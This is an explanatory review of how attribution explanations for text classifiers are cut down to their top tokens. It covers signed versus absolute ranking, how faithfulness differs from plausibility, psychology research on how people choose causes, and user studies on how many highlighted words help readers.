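# Showing only the top attributed tokens: selective explanations and the choice of cutoff

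## How a text explanation is cut down to its top tokens

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its influence on that output. In a text, the parts are tokens, which a program called a tokenizer produces by splitting the text before the model processes it. A token can be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. BERT, the language model behind many of the text classifiers in this field, splits text with WordPiece, while GPT-2 and RoBERTa use byte-pair encoding. A token's number is its attribution score, and the scores of all the tokens in a text, in order, make up the text's attribution profile.

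A long film review yields hundreds of attribution scores, too many for a reader to weigh, so most explanations keep only the k tokens with the highest scores. This is called a top-k explanation. Producing one involves several choices, and any of them can change which words the reader sees.

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier labels the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive. An attribution method gives *superb* +0.50, *thin* −0.30, *but* +0.10, *acting* +0.05, and 0 to the other five words. Positive scores count towards the label "positive" and negative scores count against it. The scores add up to +0.35.

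### Where the scores come from

The most direct method uses the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when an input value changes slightly. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, point out that a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input and can miss how much the input contributes. In a linear model that multiplies each input x by a weight w, the gradient is w, but the input contributes w times x to the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the correct contribution. Gradients also shrink towards zero where a neuron is saturated, even if the word matters a lot.

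Integrated gradients gets around saturation by starting from an empty baseline, such as a sentence whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model) are all zero. It moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the real input x and accumulates the gradients on the way:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model's score for the class it predicts.

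Other methods don't need access to the model's internals. Deletion removes one word and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. It is easy to understand, but Nguyen (2018) notes in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* that it estimates each word's contribution independently of the others. As a result, two words that provide the same evidence can both look unimportant. LIME makes many altered copies of the text, collects the model's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the scores. SHAP adds a token to different subsets of the other tokens and averages the resulting change in the model's output. A text of 30 tokens has more than a billion subsets, so in practice the software samples them.

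For SHAP and integrated gradients, the token scores plus the model's output on the baseline add up to the model's score for the predicted class. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to combine token scores into sentence scores. Plain gradients do not have this property.

A top-k explanation depends on the method used to rank the words, and different methods often give different top words. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the top 40 words from seven methods on 100 film reviews. The overlap between two methods ranged from 28.3% to 87.2%, and LIME shared less than 30% of its top 40 words with every other method. Two random selections of 40 words from a 200-word review would share 20% on average.

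### Merging, ranking, cutting, marking

Gradient methods return one number for every dimension of a token's embedding, so hundreds of numbers have to be combined into one score per token. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the two common ways to do this, taking the mean and taking the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The mean keeps the sign, but the L2 norm is never negative, so tokens ranked by it are no longer separated into those that support the prediction and those that count against it.

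Next, the scores of word pieces are combined into one score per word. *DePass* (2025), which introduces an attribution method, notes that scores may be spread over the pieces of a word, so ranking the pieces separately can push an important word down the list. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the SHAP values of the pieces, which preserves the total. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) takes the highest value among the pieces. Averaging is also possible, but it penalises words that the tokenizer splits. Suppose *thin* scores −0.30 and the tokenizer splits *superb* into *super* (+0.40) and *b* (+0.10). The sum for *superb* is 0.50 and the maximum is 0.40, but the average is only 0.25. With averaging, a display that ignored signs and had room for one word would show *thin* as the explanation of a positive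 verdict.

The most consequential choice is whether to rank tokens by signed or absolute score. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig et al., 2022) calls a token salient towards an outcome if its score is above zero and salient against it if the score is below zero. A signed ranking starts with the token that most strongly supports the prediction. An absolute ranking starts with the token that has the most influence, whether for or against the prediction. The paper also provides a measure called coverage, which is the displayed tokens' share of the total absolute attribution. In the invented sentence, that total is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.95.

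| Words shown | Signed ranking | Coverage | Absolute ranking | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | 53% | superb | 53% |
| 2 | superb, but | 63% | superb, thin | 84% |
| 3 | superb, but, acting | 68% | superb, thin, but | 95% |

An absolute ranking gives the highest coverage at every k because it picks the largest absolute scores. Under the signed ranking, *thin* comes ninth of nine, behind five words with a score of zero, so readers would see it only if the whole sentence were shown. Leaving out a word that counts against the prediction matters when the model is wrong. Nguyen describes a negative review of a Steve Martin film that a classifier labelled positive. The words *funniest* and *hilarious* were important for the prediction, and *disappointment* was among the highest-ranked words against it.

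Nguyen's deletion tests give some idea of how much opposing words usually affect a prediction. For a small neural network on film reviews, removing up to ten of the words ranked highest for the predicted class lowered its probability by about 0.24 on average, while removing up to ten of the words ranked highest against it raised the probability by about 0.07. Some of that gap may be an artefact, since a probability that starts close to 1 has little room to rise, but the gap is consistent with the common practice of showing supporting words first.

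The cutoff, the rule that decides how many tokens the reader sees, can be a count, a percentage, a threshold or a value computed from the profile. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) reports that the level of agreement between attribution methods depends on k, the number of tokens kept. The cut can also happen inside the attribution method. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set LIME to use five features, so the linear model that produced the weights had only those five.

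Once the tokens are chosen, a display can highlight them in the full text, list them with their weights, or hide everything else. Lu and colleagues replaced each hidden word with a dot, which would turn the signed top two into ". . . . but . . . superb". The absolute top two would appear as ". . . thin . . . . superb", and the display would need a second colour or a minus sign to show that *thin* counted against the prediction.

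### Words chosen after the prediction, and words the prediction depends on

A top-k explanation is post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure picked the two words after the classifier had processed all nine and produced its label. In a select-then-predict model, one component, the selector, first picks words from the text, and another, the predictor, then produces the label from those words alone. The output can look identical to a top-k explanation. The selected words are called a rationale, a term for any subset of the input text offered as the reason for a prediction, including passages that human annotators mark.

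Extracted rationales are attractive because they guarantee that the predictor used no tokens outside the rationale. If the selector passes on only *but* and *superb*, the predictor cannot have used *thin*. A top-k explanation gives no such guarantee, and only a further test can show whether the classifier would still predict "positive" if given only *but* and *superb*.

This guarantee is limited, however, because the selector has processed the full text and may in effect have already made the decision, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. In their example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. A selector could settle on "negative" because *Iran* correlates with negative reviews in its training data, then pass on the more plausible word *disappointed*. The positions of the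 selected words can also reveal the label. When Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network on these positions alone, it recovered the label of film reviews 69% of the time for one select-then-predict model from 2016, where chance is 50%. They note that this shows the predictor could use the signal, but doesn't prove that it does.

They also object to the word "rationale" because it attributes a human intent to the selection that the model's behavior may not support. They propose predicting from the full text, selecting words afterwards, and then checking that those words alone produce the same label. An ordinary top-k explanation follows the same order but omits the check.

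### Faithful, plausible, useful for prediction

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it matches the reasons people would give, and so how convincing they find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must evaluate the two separately, since an explanation can easily have one without the other. Suppose the classifier had learned from its training data that reviews with a *but* in the middle tend to end positively. An explanation that shows *but* would be faithful, though most readers would find it odd. Lyu and colleagues observe that when an explanation looks odd, either the model reasons oddly or the explanation is wrong about the model.

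People cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because they would already need to know what the model used. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by erasing tokens. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction drops when the selected tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how well those tokens alone preserve it. Coverage compares the displayed tokens with the rest of the attribution profile, so it does not measure faithfulness to the model. If the profile is wrong about the model, a display with 95% coverage passes on 95% of the error. Feldhus and colleagues likewise distinguish the scores' faithfulness to the model from a summary's faithfulness to the scores.

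Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's output. It is the most practical of the three properties, and most experiments with human readers try to measure it. But good performance by users is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its decisions.

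### Three tasks under one name

Experiments on explanations set their readers quite different tasks, and papers often discuss the results together.

Some studies ask people to guess the model's output on the same text that the explanation is about. In a 2017 study by Nguyen, crowdworkers read a full text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed the system's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The sample included correct and incorrect predictions of both classes, with up to 50 texts in each of these four groups. If the groups are equal in size, someone who ignores the highlights and always gives the true label scores only 50%. This task is weak because the explanation can reveal the answer. Signed top words are by definition the evidence for the model's label, so a reader who sees *superb* hardly needs to understand the classifier to guess the label.

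Other researchers ask people for the true label. Lu and colleagues showed only the top words of texts that a BERT classifier had processed, and counted an answer as correct when it matched the dataset's label. Zafar and colleagues highlighted the top 10% of tokens and also scored answers against the true label. They argue that their models were almost always right, so predicting the label was nearly equivalent to predicting the model's output, and that real users often want help finding the correct answer. The two tasks differ only when the model is wrong. If the reviewer in the invented example disliked the film, a reader who answers "positive" has predicted the model's output correctly but got the label wrong.

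The most demanding task is to predict the model's output on an input that the explanation does not cover. Hase and Bansal tested this in two forms. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with explanations and then predicted the model's output on new inputs without explanations. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, the model's output and its explanation, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. Hase and Bansal balanced the data by model correctness so that participants could not do well by guessing the true label. Later work applies the idea to language models that answer questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators judge whether a model's written explanation implies an answer to an altered question, and set the question aside if the explanation implies none. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026)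 replace the human reader with a language model, which receives the top-ranked tokens or sentences behind one answer and predicts the answer to another question about the same passage.

The best cut for one of these tasks can be a poor one for another. For guessing the label of the original sentence, "superb, but" is the easier explanation because both words support the prediction. Suppose that the classifier answers "positive" whenever the sum of the scores is above zero, and that *superb* is replaced with *adequate*, which scores 0, while the other scores stay the same. The sum falls from +0.35 to −0.15 and the label flips. A reader who saw *superb* marked for the prediction and *thin* marked against it has grounds to expect the flip. A reader who saw only "superb, but" is left with *but*, which still supports the original prediction.

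## The argument for showing only a few causes

Space is one reason to cut an attribution profile down to its top tokens. Psychology supplies another: people explain events to each other by naming a few causes, so a short list of words should suit them better than a complete list of scores. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A full attribution gives every token a score, so it is as long as the text.
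2. People explain and understand events through a few selected causes.
3. Further items cost the reader attention or mislead.
4. The highest scores pick out the causes worth giving.

Therefore an explanation should show only the top tokens.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest reading a heatmap, which shades every word by its score, as a collection of claims about which word in each pair matters more. The nine words of the invented sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" make 36 pairs, and a 200-word review makes 19,900. Readers don't have to work through them all, because the shading draws their attention to the dark words. They do the selecting themselves, though they may misjudge what the shading means. The length of a full attribution therefore shows that someone has to select, but not that the designer should do so before the reader sees anything.

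### What the experiments on everyday explanation tested

Much of the support for the claim about people comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), which reviews more than 250 social science publications. One of its main findings is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes, sometimes from an enormous number, and treat those as the explanation.

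One reason people cite only a few causes, according to the psychologist Denis Hilton, is that causal chains are often too large to comprehend. In his example, a Mr Jones dies when a truck hits his car. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but Hilton's diagram of it has over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident, and people cite only a handful of them.

The story comes from an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky. Participants imagined that they belonged to Jones's family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". In one version Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants tended to undo whichever event was out of the ordinary. When they instead imagined belonging to the family of the truck's teenage driver, who was on drugs, they more often undid something the driver had done. The experiment tested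 which event people change in their minds, not how many causes they want or whether they understand the accident better after hearing three causes than after hearing ten.

*Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010) found that people tend to prefer the most recent cause in a chain of physical events, but trace the outcome back to an earlier cause if that cause is a human action. Miller describes a scenario of this kind, in which ice on a road causes an accident. The water came from a storm, someone's carelessness or someone spraying the road on purpose, and participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation.

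Experiments on simplicity bear more directly on how many causes to show. Miller reports one by Read and Marcus-Newhall about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred "she is pregnant" to an explanation that combined a lack of exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. In the four experiments of *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionate evidence before they favoured the explanation with more causes. However, these experiments asked people to choose between rival explanations, such as pregnancy or three separate problems. If a classifier used *superb*, *thin* and *but*, showing only *superb* leaves out part of a single explanation.

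When causes are compatible, people don't always prefer fewer. In a study by Leddo and colleagues that Miller also covers, participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as a more likely explanation for Fred's trip to a restaurant than either cause alone. McClure and Hilton later found that people still choose the goal (such as hunger) alone as the best explanation, unless the precondition (such as having money) is unlikely.

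Most of this research concerns people who give or rate explanations. *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024) tested what people learn from receiving them. Participants tried to work out the rule behind the outcomes of random draws from urns. Those who also received judgments about which cause was responsible came significantly closer to the rule than those who had only the observations or other explanations of causal relevance. This is good evidence that people can learn something from being told a selected cause.

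Citing only a few causes probably works because listeners can infer from the speaker's choice how the causes produced the outcome. In an experiment with 215 people, *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026) found that participants cited the rarer cause when the outcome needed both causes, and the more common one when either was enough. A listener who knows how rare each cause is can therefore infer from the one cited whether both were needed. The top tokens of an attribution profile are selected on a different principle, so a reader who makes the same kind of inference from them could misunderstand the model.

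Highlighting also differs from the explanations studied in psychology, which people put into words. Someone who asks about a car accident usually can't see the causes that the speaker leaves out, whereas a reader of a highlighted review can see the whole text. In an earlier experiment with 284 people, *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) found that participants were disproportionately likely to cite causes they had to infer rather than observe. The paper suggests that they may have wanted to pass on the benefit of their inference. By that standard, marking *superb* in a positive review is a poor explanation, because any reader could have guessed that the word mattered.

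### The cost of further items

Plenty of evidence shows that explanations can burden people. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a series of user studies in which people found the output of popular explanation methods distracting, slow to use and mentally demanding. Some experiments with text classifiers also suggest that showing readers extra words can lead them to the wrong label.

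But incomplete explanations have drawbacks too. Miller describes a study in which Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they gave all the underlying causes). The researchers then asked participants why the system had recommended each song. Participants understood best when explanations were both sound and complete, though these took effort to follow. They liked sound but incomplete explanations least, and these also took more effort and led to more requests for clarification.

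A top-k explanation with accurate scores is sound but incomplete. The comparison with a song recommender is limited, since a recommender may have far fewer causes to list than a long review has words, and a complete explanation must become unmanageable at some length. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that explanations should be sound, be complete and not overwhelm the reader. The third principle conflicts with the other two, and the study doesn't establish how many words would overwhelm a reader of text. Readers' limited attention is therefore a reason to stop somewhere, but it doesn't follow that every word after the first few does more harm than good.

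### Large scores and good explanations

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that high-scoring tokens are the causes worth giving. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, tested a similar inference. In four experiments on bad outcomes such as a forest fire, people rated how well each cause explained the outcome, how much it changed the outcome's probability, and how far society could control it. They rated voluntary actions as better explanations than physical causes. Measures of the change in probability generally did not predict this preference, but perceived control accounted for it.

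A deletion score is also a change in probability. Words in a review are neither deliberate nor accidental, so the preference for voluntary causes has no direct equivalent in highlighted text. Still, the result counts against assuming that people want to hear about the largest change in probability. Hilton and colleagues found that people's preferences followed their judgments of sufficiency (whether a cause is enough to bring about the outcome) more closely than covariation (whether cause and outcome occur together). If this carries over to text, a designer who wants to imitate human selection should look for a set of words that preserves the prediction on its own, which may not be the set with the highest individual scores.

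People also favour abnormal causes. They find "faulty seals" a better explanation for the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion than "oxygen in the atmosphere", although the explosion needed both, because oxygen is present at every launch. McHugh (2024), in *Causal selection and causal decision theory*, illustrates the same tendency with the choice between blaming a forest fire on a match and blaming it on oxygen. Attribution methods don't account for what the reader takes for granted. If a classifier relies heavily on a word that appears in almost every film review, that word can get a high score in all of them.

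Redundant causes show how far the two kinds of selection can diverge. Suppose a review contains both *superb* and *brilliant*, and either word is enough for the label "positive". Deleting one leaves the other in place, so both get a deletion score of zero. Miller discusses a measure of responsibility by Chockler and Halpern that handles this case differently:

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. The label depends on *superb* after one change, the removal of *brilliant*, so *superb* has a responsibility of 1/2. *Brilliant* has the same responsibility, although a ranking by deletion would put both words at the bottom. Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the measure with teams whose members counted triangles in a picture, and it predicted how participants divided responsibility better than a simple counterfactual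 test. If people treated words as they treated the causes in *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution*, they would name whichever of the two words is more common.

People who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than something else. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In Miller's example, a program classifies a picture of an arthropod as a fly, and the user asks why it isn't a beetle. Pointing to its six legs doesn't answer the question, because beetles also have six legs, but pointing to its five eyes does, because the beetle in his example has two. Chin-Parker and Cantelon found the same tendency in an experiment with pictures of robots. Participants who described a robot mentioned many features, while those who explained why it belonged to a category focused on the features that set the category apart.

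With two classes, the foil is the other class, so evidence for "positive" is evidence against "negative". With four news categories, the foil has to be specified, because a word can raise the scores for both "technology" and "business", and then it can't explain why the model chose one over the other. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation has a foil, including those from LIME and SHAP, but that the foil may not be one the reader has in mind. LIME compares the text with many altered copies, many of which aren't natural language.

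They propose a procedure that makes the foil explicit. The user chooses a class that the model did not predict and marks a set of words h that seems to support it. The model then receives only those words. If it still doesn't predict the foil, the user learns that the model doesn't treat h as evidence for it. If it does predict the foil, the procedure searches for the shortest extension of h that restores the original prediction c:

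h_c = the smallest set that contains h and at least one more word, such that the model predicts c from h_c alone

The added words are the answer to "why c rather than the foil?". One example is a news story about a flaw in Siemens phones that might hurt the company's profits. The correct label is "business", but a BERT classifier chose "science and technology". Given the body of the story without its headline, the model chose "business". Adding any one of *Siemens*, *Cell* or *Users* from the headline was enough to bring back the error.

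For the invented sentence, the procedure gives the contrastive explanation "thin, superb", if the classifier again predicts "positive" whenever the scores add up to more than zero. A reader who expected "negative" would mark *thin* (−0.30), and the classifier would predict "negative" from that word alone. Adding *superb* (+0.50) raises the sum to +0.20 and restores "positive", while adding *but* or *acting*, or both, would not. The absolute ranking gives the same two words, while the signed ranking gives "superb, but". Jacovi and Goldberg show examples of their method but don't test it on people, so how much it helps readers is an open question.

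Readers with different purposes may need different causes for the same prediction, so a single ranking by score can't put the right ones first for everyone. Lai and colleagues distinguish three goals. Someone who wants help judging a review needs the words relevant to sentiment, here *superb* and *thin*. A developer looking for errors needs the abnormal words, and would be more interested in *but*, a conjunction that few people would consider praise. Someone who wants a different outcome, such as a rejected loan applicant, needs the factors that are easiest to change.

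### What a cut can hide

Lai and colleagues acknowledge another problem with imitating human explanation. People rarely explain their reasoning to help listeners find flaws in it, but users of a classifier often need explanations for that purpose, and they cannot object to a cue that isn't shown.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a user who wants to dispute a model's decision. The user may argue that a marked word should have led to another result, or that the model wrongly ignored an unmarked word. In a made-up example, a long and mixed review of a book holder gets the label "positive", and the explanation marks only the word *nice*. If the user claims that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision, the explanation can't confirm or refute this, because unmarked words may also have influenced the result.

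A top-k explanation has this weakness at every k. If the display stopped at ten words and *Iran*, the objectionable cue in their film example, ranked eleventh, readers could not distinguish it from a word with a score of zero. If the coverage were stated, they would know how much attribution is missing, but not which words received it.

Repeated short explanations may also distort a reader's general picture of the model. Lombrozo found that people who commit to a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimate how common its cause is. Those experiments did not involve highlighted text, but a reader who sees only *superb* highlighted in review after review could similarly come to think that this one word almost entirely determines the model's predictions.

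### Filtering the words by human judgment

One response to these objections is to keep the attribution scores but let people's judgments decide which high-scoring words to emphasise. Lai and colleagues built such a system for film reviews and tested it in two experiments. They trained its classifier, a BERT model, on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. The classifier's accuracy was 85.2%.

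For each review, LIME supplied the ten words with the highest importance scores, whether they pointed to a positive or negative verdict. Positive words were shown in blue and negative words in red, with darker shades for higher scores. People then gave their views on a sample of reviews, and a small statistical model learned from their answers to predict whether a person would consider a word relevant to sentiment. In new reviews, the system greyed out the words it predicted people would consider irrelevant, but readers could still see that these words had high importance scores.

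The first experiment had 118 participants in three groups. A control group saw the unfiltered explanations. A second group began by writing down the words they would use to judge ten sample reviews, and a third began by agreeing or disagreeing with the words LIME had picked in those reviews. Each person in these two groups then got a personal filter. All three groups judged the sentiment of the same 20 reviews with help from the model, which was wrong on half of them.

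The filter had no statistically significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09) or on over-reliance, the share of wrong predictions that participants accepted (p = 0.06). If anything, the group that wrote down its own words did slightly worse than the others. Its members listed an average of only 11.1 different words each, most of them positive, compared with 51.9 in the group that criticised LIME's choices. Their filters often greyed out useful words such as *best* and *like*. Participants with filters rated the AI as more useful and felt they understood it better, but they also found the task more demanding, probably because of the extra work at the start.

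Errors in this experiment clustered on two of the 20 reviews, which made the results hard to generalise. The second experiment therefore included randomly drawn reviews. It had 161 participants, who gave no input of their own. A single filter, trained on the majority opinion of the people who had criticised LIME's words in the first experiment, served everyone. The results for the random reviews were much better:

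| Random reviews | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the model | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Over-reliance on wrong predictions | 44.4% | 31.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Since half of the predictions were wrong, it can be calculated from these figures that participants accepted correct predictions 93.6% of the time without the filter and 95.1% with it. So participants were better at rejecting errors with the filter, and they were not more suspicious of the model in general. On the fixed set of 20 reviews, however, the second experiment again found no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance, and the trend was slightly negative.

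The gain would be smaller in ordinary use, where the model is wrong less often. If participants behaved the same way with a model that was right 85.2% of the time, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to about 91%.

Lai and colleagues think the filter helped because it removed words that supported the wrong label. In one positive review that the model had called negative, LIME marked *this* and *to* as negative, and a filter based on criticism of LIME's highlights turned both words grey. Across the random reviews that the model got wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct label rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. This depends on people knowing the task well. Most adults can tell which words matter in a film review, but they might filter a medical or legal text badly.

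The benefit in the two experiments may have come from choosing better words or simply from colouring fewer. Neither experiment included a group that saw an equally short selection chosen by score alone, and a defence of top-k explanations would need that comparison. Both measured how well participants judged the review, but participants were asked only whether they felt they understood the model, not to predict what it would do.

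The filter makes the highlights more plausible by moving them towards what people expect. The words it most often greyed out in the criticism group included *no*, *not* and *bad*, which are surely relevant to some negative reviews. And if the model did rely on *this* and *to*, those words were the best evidence that something was wrong with it. Greying them out leaves them visible, but hiding them completely would make a bad model look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because the reader wants to understand the decision and a plausible explanation serves to justify it. Lai and colleagues recognise the conflict with faithfulness and recommend keeping the full explanation visible where faithfulness is critical, for example in debugging.

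### Choosing an explanation for each decision

A system can also select among whole explanations. *Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022) uses an algorithm to decide which kinds of explanation to show each person for each question. The participants played Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players see a question word by word, with the hardest clues first, and compete to interrupt with the correct answer. Answering early is valuable but risky, so a player has to judge quickly whether to trust the AI's current guess.

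The player always saw the guess, which came from a system based on BERT. The algorithm could add a list of the top five guesses with their confidence, similar questions from the training data, highlights in the question, highlights in those similar questions, and a suggestion about whether to answer now. These made 20 possible combinations. The algorithm estimated how well the player would do with each combination, tried them out, and updated its estimates after every question. This is a bandit method, which balances using the option that has worked best so far against trying others that might work better.

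Feng and Boyd-Graber ran the system with 20 crowdworkers, who each answered 60 questions on their own, and with 20 expert players, who competed over 144 questions. They scored players by expected wins, which gives more credit for earlier answers. A correct answer halfway through a question was worth 0.3 points, and one at the end was worth 0.05.

Selective explanations gave both experts and crowdworkers their highest average score of any condition that combined a person with the AI. Experts scored higher with them than with all the explanations at once, and higher than the AI playing alone. Crowdworkers scored only slightly higher with them than with all the explanations, and only matched the AI. Because the 20 experts and 20 crowdworkers were divided among several conditions, each average comes from few players.

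The result supports the view that showing everything isn't best, at least under time pressure, and suggests that the right selection changes with experience. In the experts' games, the algorithm at first favoured the list of alternative guesses, perhaps because it was the easiest to interpret. It took about 60 questions to settle on highlights in the question as the most useful, followed by similar training questions and then the alternatives. Someone who tested the players only in the first half hour might have concluded that highlights were not worth showing.

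But the algorithm could only switch the highlights on or off. The highlights marked every token with a normalised attribution score above a fixed threshold of 0.15. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose their settings after internal trials. They note that the algorithm could also learn how many tokens to highlight, which would adapt the cutoff to each person, but they did not try this because more options would require more data from each player.

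### The intentions that readers see in highlights

Even a well-chosen set of words can mislead readers who misunderstand how it was produced. People readily see intentions where there are none. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants described moving geometric shapes in terms of emotions and purposes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people do the same with models. If a translation system keeps using a masculine form for "doctor", users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, though it has no explicit system of beliefs.

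They call this social attribution, and distinguish it from causal attribution, the account of what actually led to the output. An explanation can be accurate about the causes and still mislead, because readers assume a purpose behind it that the system doesn't have. Readers of highlighted text are likely to make one of two assumptions. They may take the highlights as a summary, meaning that the model first picked out the important parts and then based its decision on them. Or they may take the highlights as evidence, meaning that the model decided first and the highlights support the decision.

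Jacovi and Goldberg break these down into separate claims that a reader might believe. An ordinary top-k explanation justifies only some of them:

| What a reader may believe | Whether it holds for a top-k explanation |
|---|---|
| The marked words support the decision | Yes, if the ranking is signed and the scores are faithful |
| The selection came after the decision | Yes |
| The marked words are enough for the decision | Unknown without a test |
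| The selection did not depend on the decision | No, if the scores are for the predicted class |
| The selection came before the decision | No |
| The marked words hold all the information behind the decision | No, unless the remaining words had no influence |

Readers are therefore mostly right to treat the highlights as evidence and mostly wrong to treat them as a summary. The mistake matters most for the hidden words, because a reader who expects a summary assumes that the model didn't need them and sees no reason to ask about *thin*. Jacovi and Goldberg derive these readings from examples and research on human explanation. They did not survey readers to find out how common each one is, so the size of the problem remains unknown.

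Making highlights fit people's expectations isn't a complete solution. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* warns that social attribution can make explanations more plausible without regard for their faithfulness. A display that looks like a thoughtful summary may earn more trust than the scores deserve.

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to check that the selected words alone produce the same label. This would show whether the selected words are enough, but not which words to select. In the invented sentence, "superb, but" adds up to +0.60 and "superb, thin" to +0.20, so both selections pass the check, but only the second shows that anything counted against the film.

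## How well people guess the label from the top words alone

Two experiments tested how many words readers need to guess a text's label when they can't see the rest of it. In one, five words were often enough. In the other, a selected 10% of a review was no more useful than random passages of the same length. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in text length, how the words were chosen and how answers were scored.

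### Five to forty words

In their 2024 experiment, Lu and colleagues used two BERT classifiers, one for IMDB film reviews and one for AG News, which contains short news items about world affairs, sports, business and science. They took 100 texts from each dataset that the classifier had labelled correctly. Seven attribution methods and a random baseline ranked the words in each text, and readers saw the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words in their original positions, with dots replacing the rest. This made 4,000 displays per dataset.

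The readers came from the Japanese crowdsourcing platform Lancers, so many were probably reading English as a second language. They chose a label or answered "I don't know". Five people judged each display, and nobody saw the same text twice, so nobody could rely on words remembered from a longer display. The group's answer counted as correct only if the true label got more votes than every other option, including "I don't know". For film reviews, that took at least three of the five votes.

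| Texts and ranking | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 30 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, integrated gradients | 74% | 81% | 87% | 80% | 87% |
| IMDB, random | 25% | 42% | 41% | 55% | 54% |
| AG News, integrated gradients | 79% | 81% | 87% | 79% | 80% |
| AG News, random | 46% | 57% | 70% | 77% | 73% |

Integrated gradients had the best overall score on both datasets. Showing 20 words instead of 5 raised its accuracy by 13 points on IMDB and 8 on AG News, but there was no clear trend after that. With 100 texts, each of its percentages has a margin of error of roughly seven to nine points, so the drops at 30 words could be due to chance. Random words could score below 50% on IMDB because "I don't know" counted as wrong.

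The AG News figures for 40 words should be read differently because the items are so short. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) prints a 39-word item in full, and a 40-word display would show all of it. If that length is typical, the 40-word test is close to a test with the full text, and the displays must have been almost identical across the eight rankings. Accuracy still ranged from 73% to 81%, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance.

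The choice of attribution method mattered more than the number of words. On IMDB, LIME scored only 30% with 5 words and 44% with 40, and it scored lower overall than random words. Gradient times input and DeepLIFT, a method that traces the output back through the model's neurons, also failed to beat random words significantly on both datasets. Yet LIME had come first in earlier automated tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so words that affect a model's output may do little to help people guess the label.

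Average accuracy across the seven methods rose from 57% with 5 words to 71% with 40 on IMDB, and from 61% to 78% on AG News. A very short display therefore works well only if the ranking puts informative words first; otherwise, readers benefit from seeing more.

### When more words turn a right answer wrong

Lu and colleagues call it a flip when readers recognise the label from a shorter display but not from a longer one. In their example, readers recognised a film review as negative from its top 5 and 10 words, ranked by integrated gradients, but not from its top 20, 30 or 40. The words *problem* and *ruins* appeared in the ten-word display and all the longer ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that *well* and *movie* misled people. Out of context, *well* can look like praise even if it wasn't praise in the review.

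With integrated gradients, 28 of the 100 IMDB film reviews and 15 of the 100 AG News items flipped. With LIME, 54 and 23 did. Across all eight rankings, including the random one, 38% of cases flipped on IMDB and 21% on AG News. Lu and colleagues think single words can easily change the apparent sentiment of a review. With pictures, by contrast, someone who has recognised a cat from a few pixels will rarely stop recognising it when more appear.

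Longer displays also helped with some texts. For integrated gradients on IMDB, readers recognised 52 reviews at every length. Another 28 were flips, and Lu and colleagues count the remaining 20 as cases where more words helped. That count overstates the benefit because it includes any reviews that readers never recognised.

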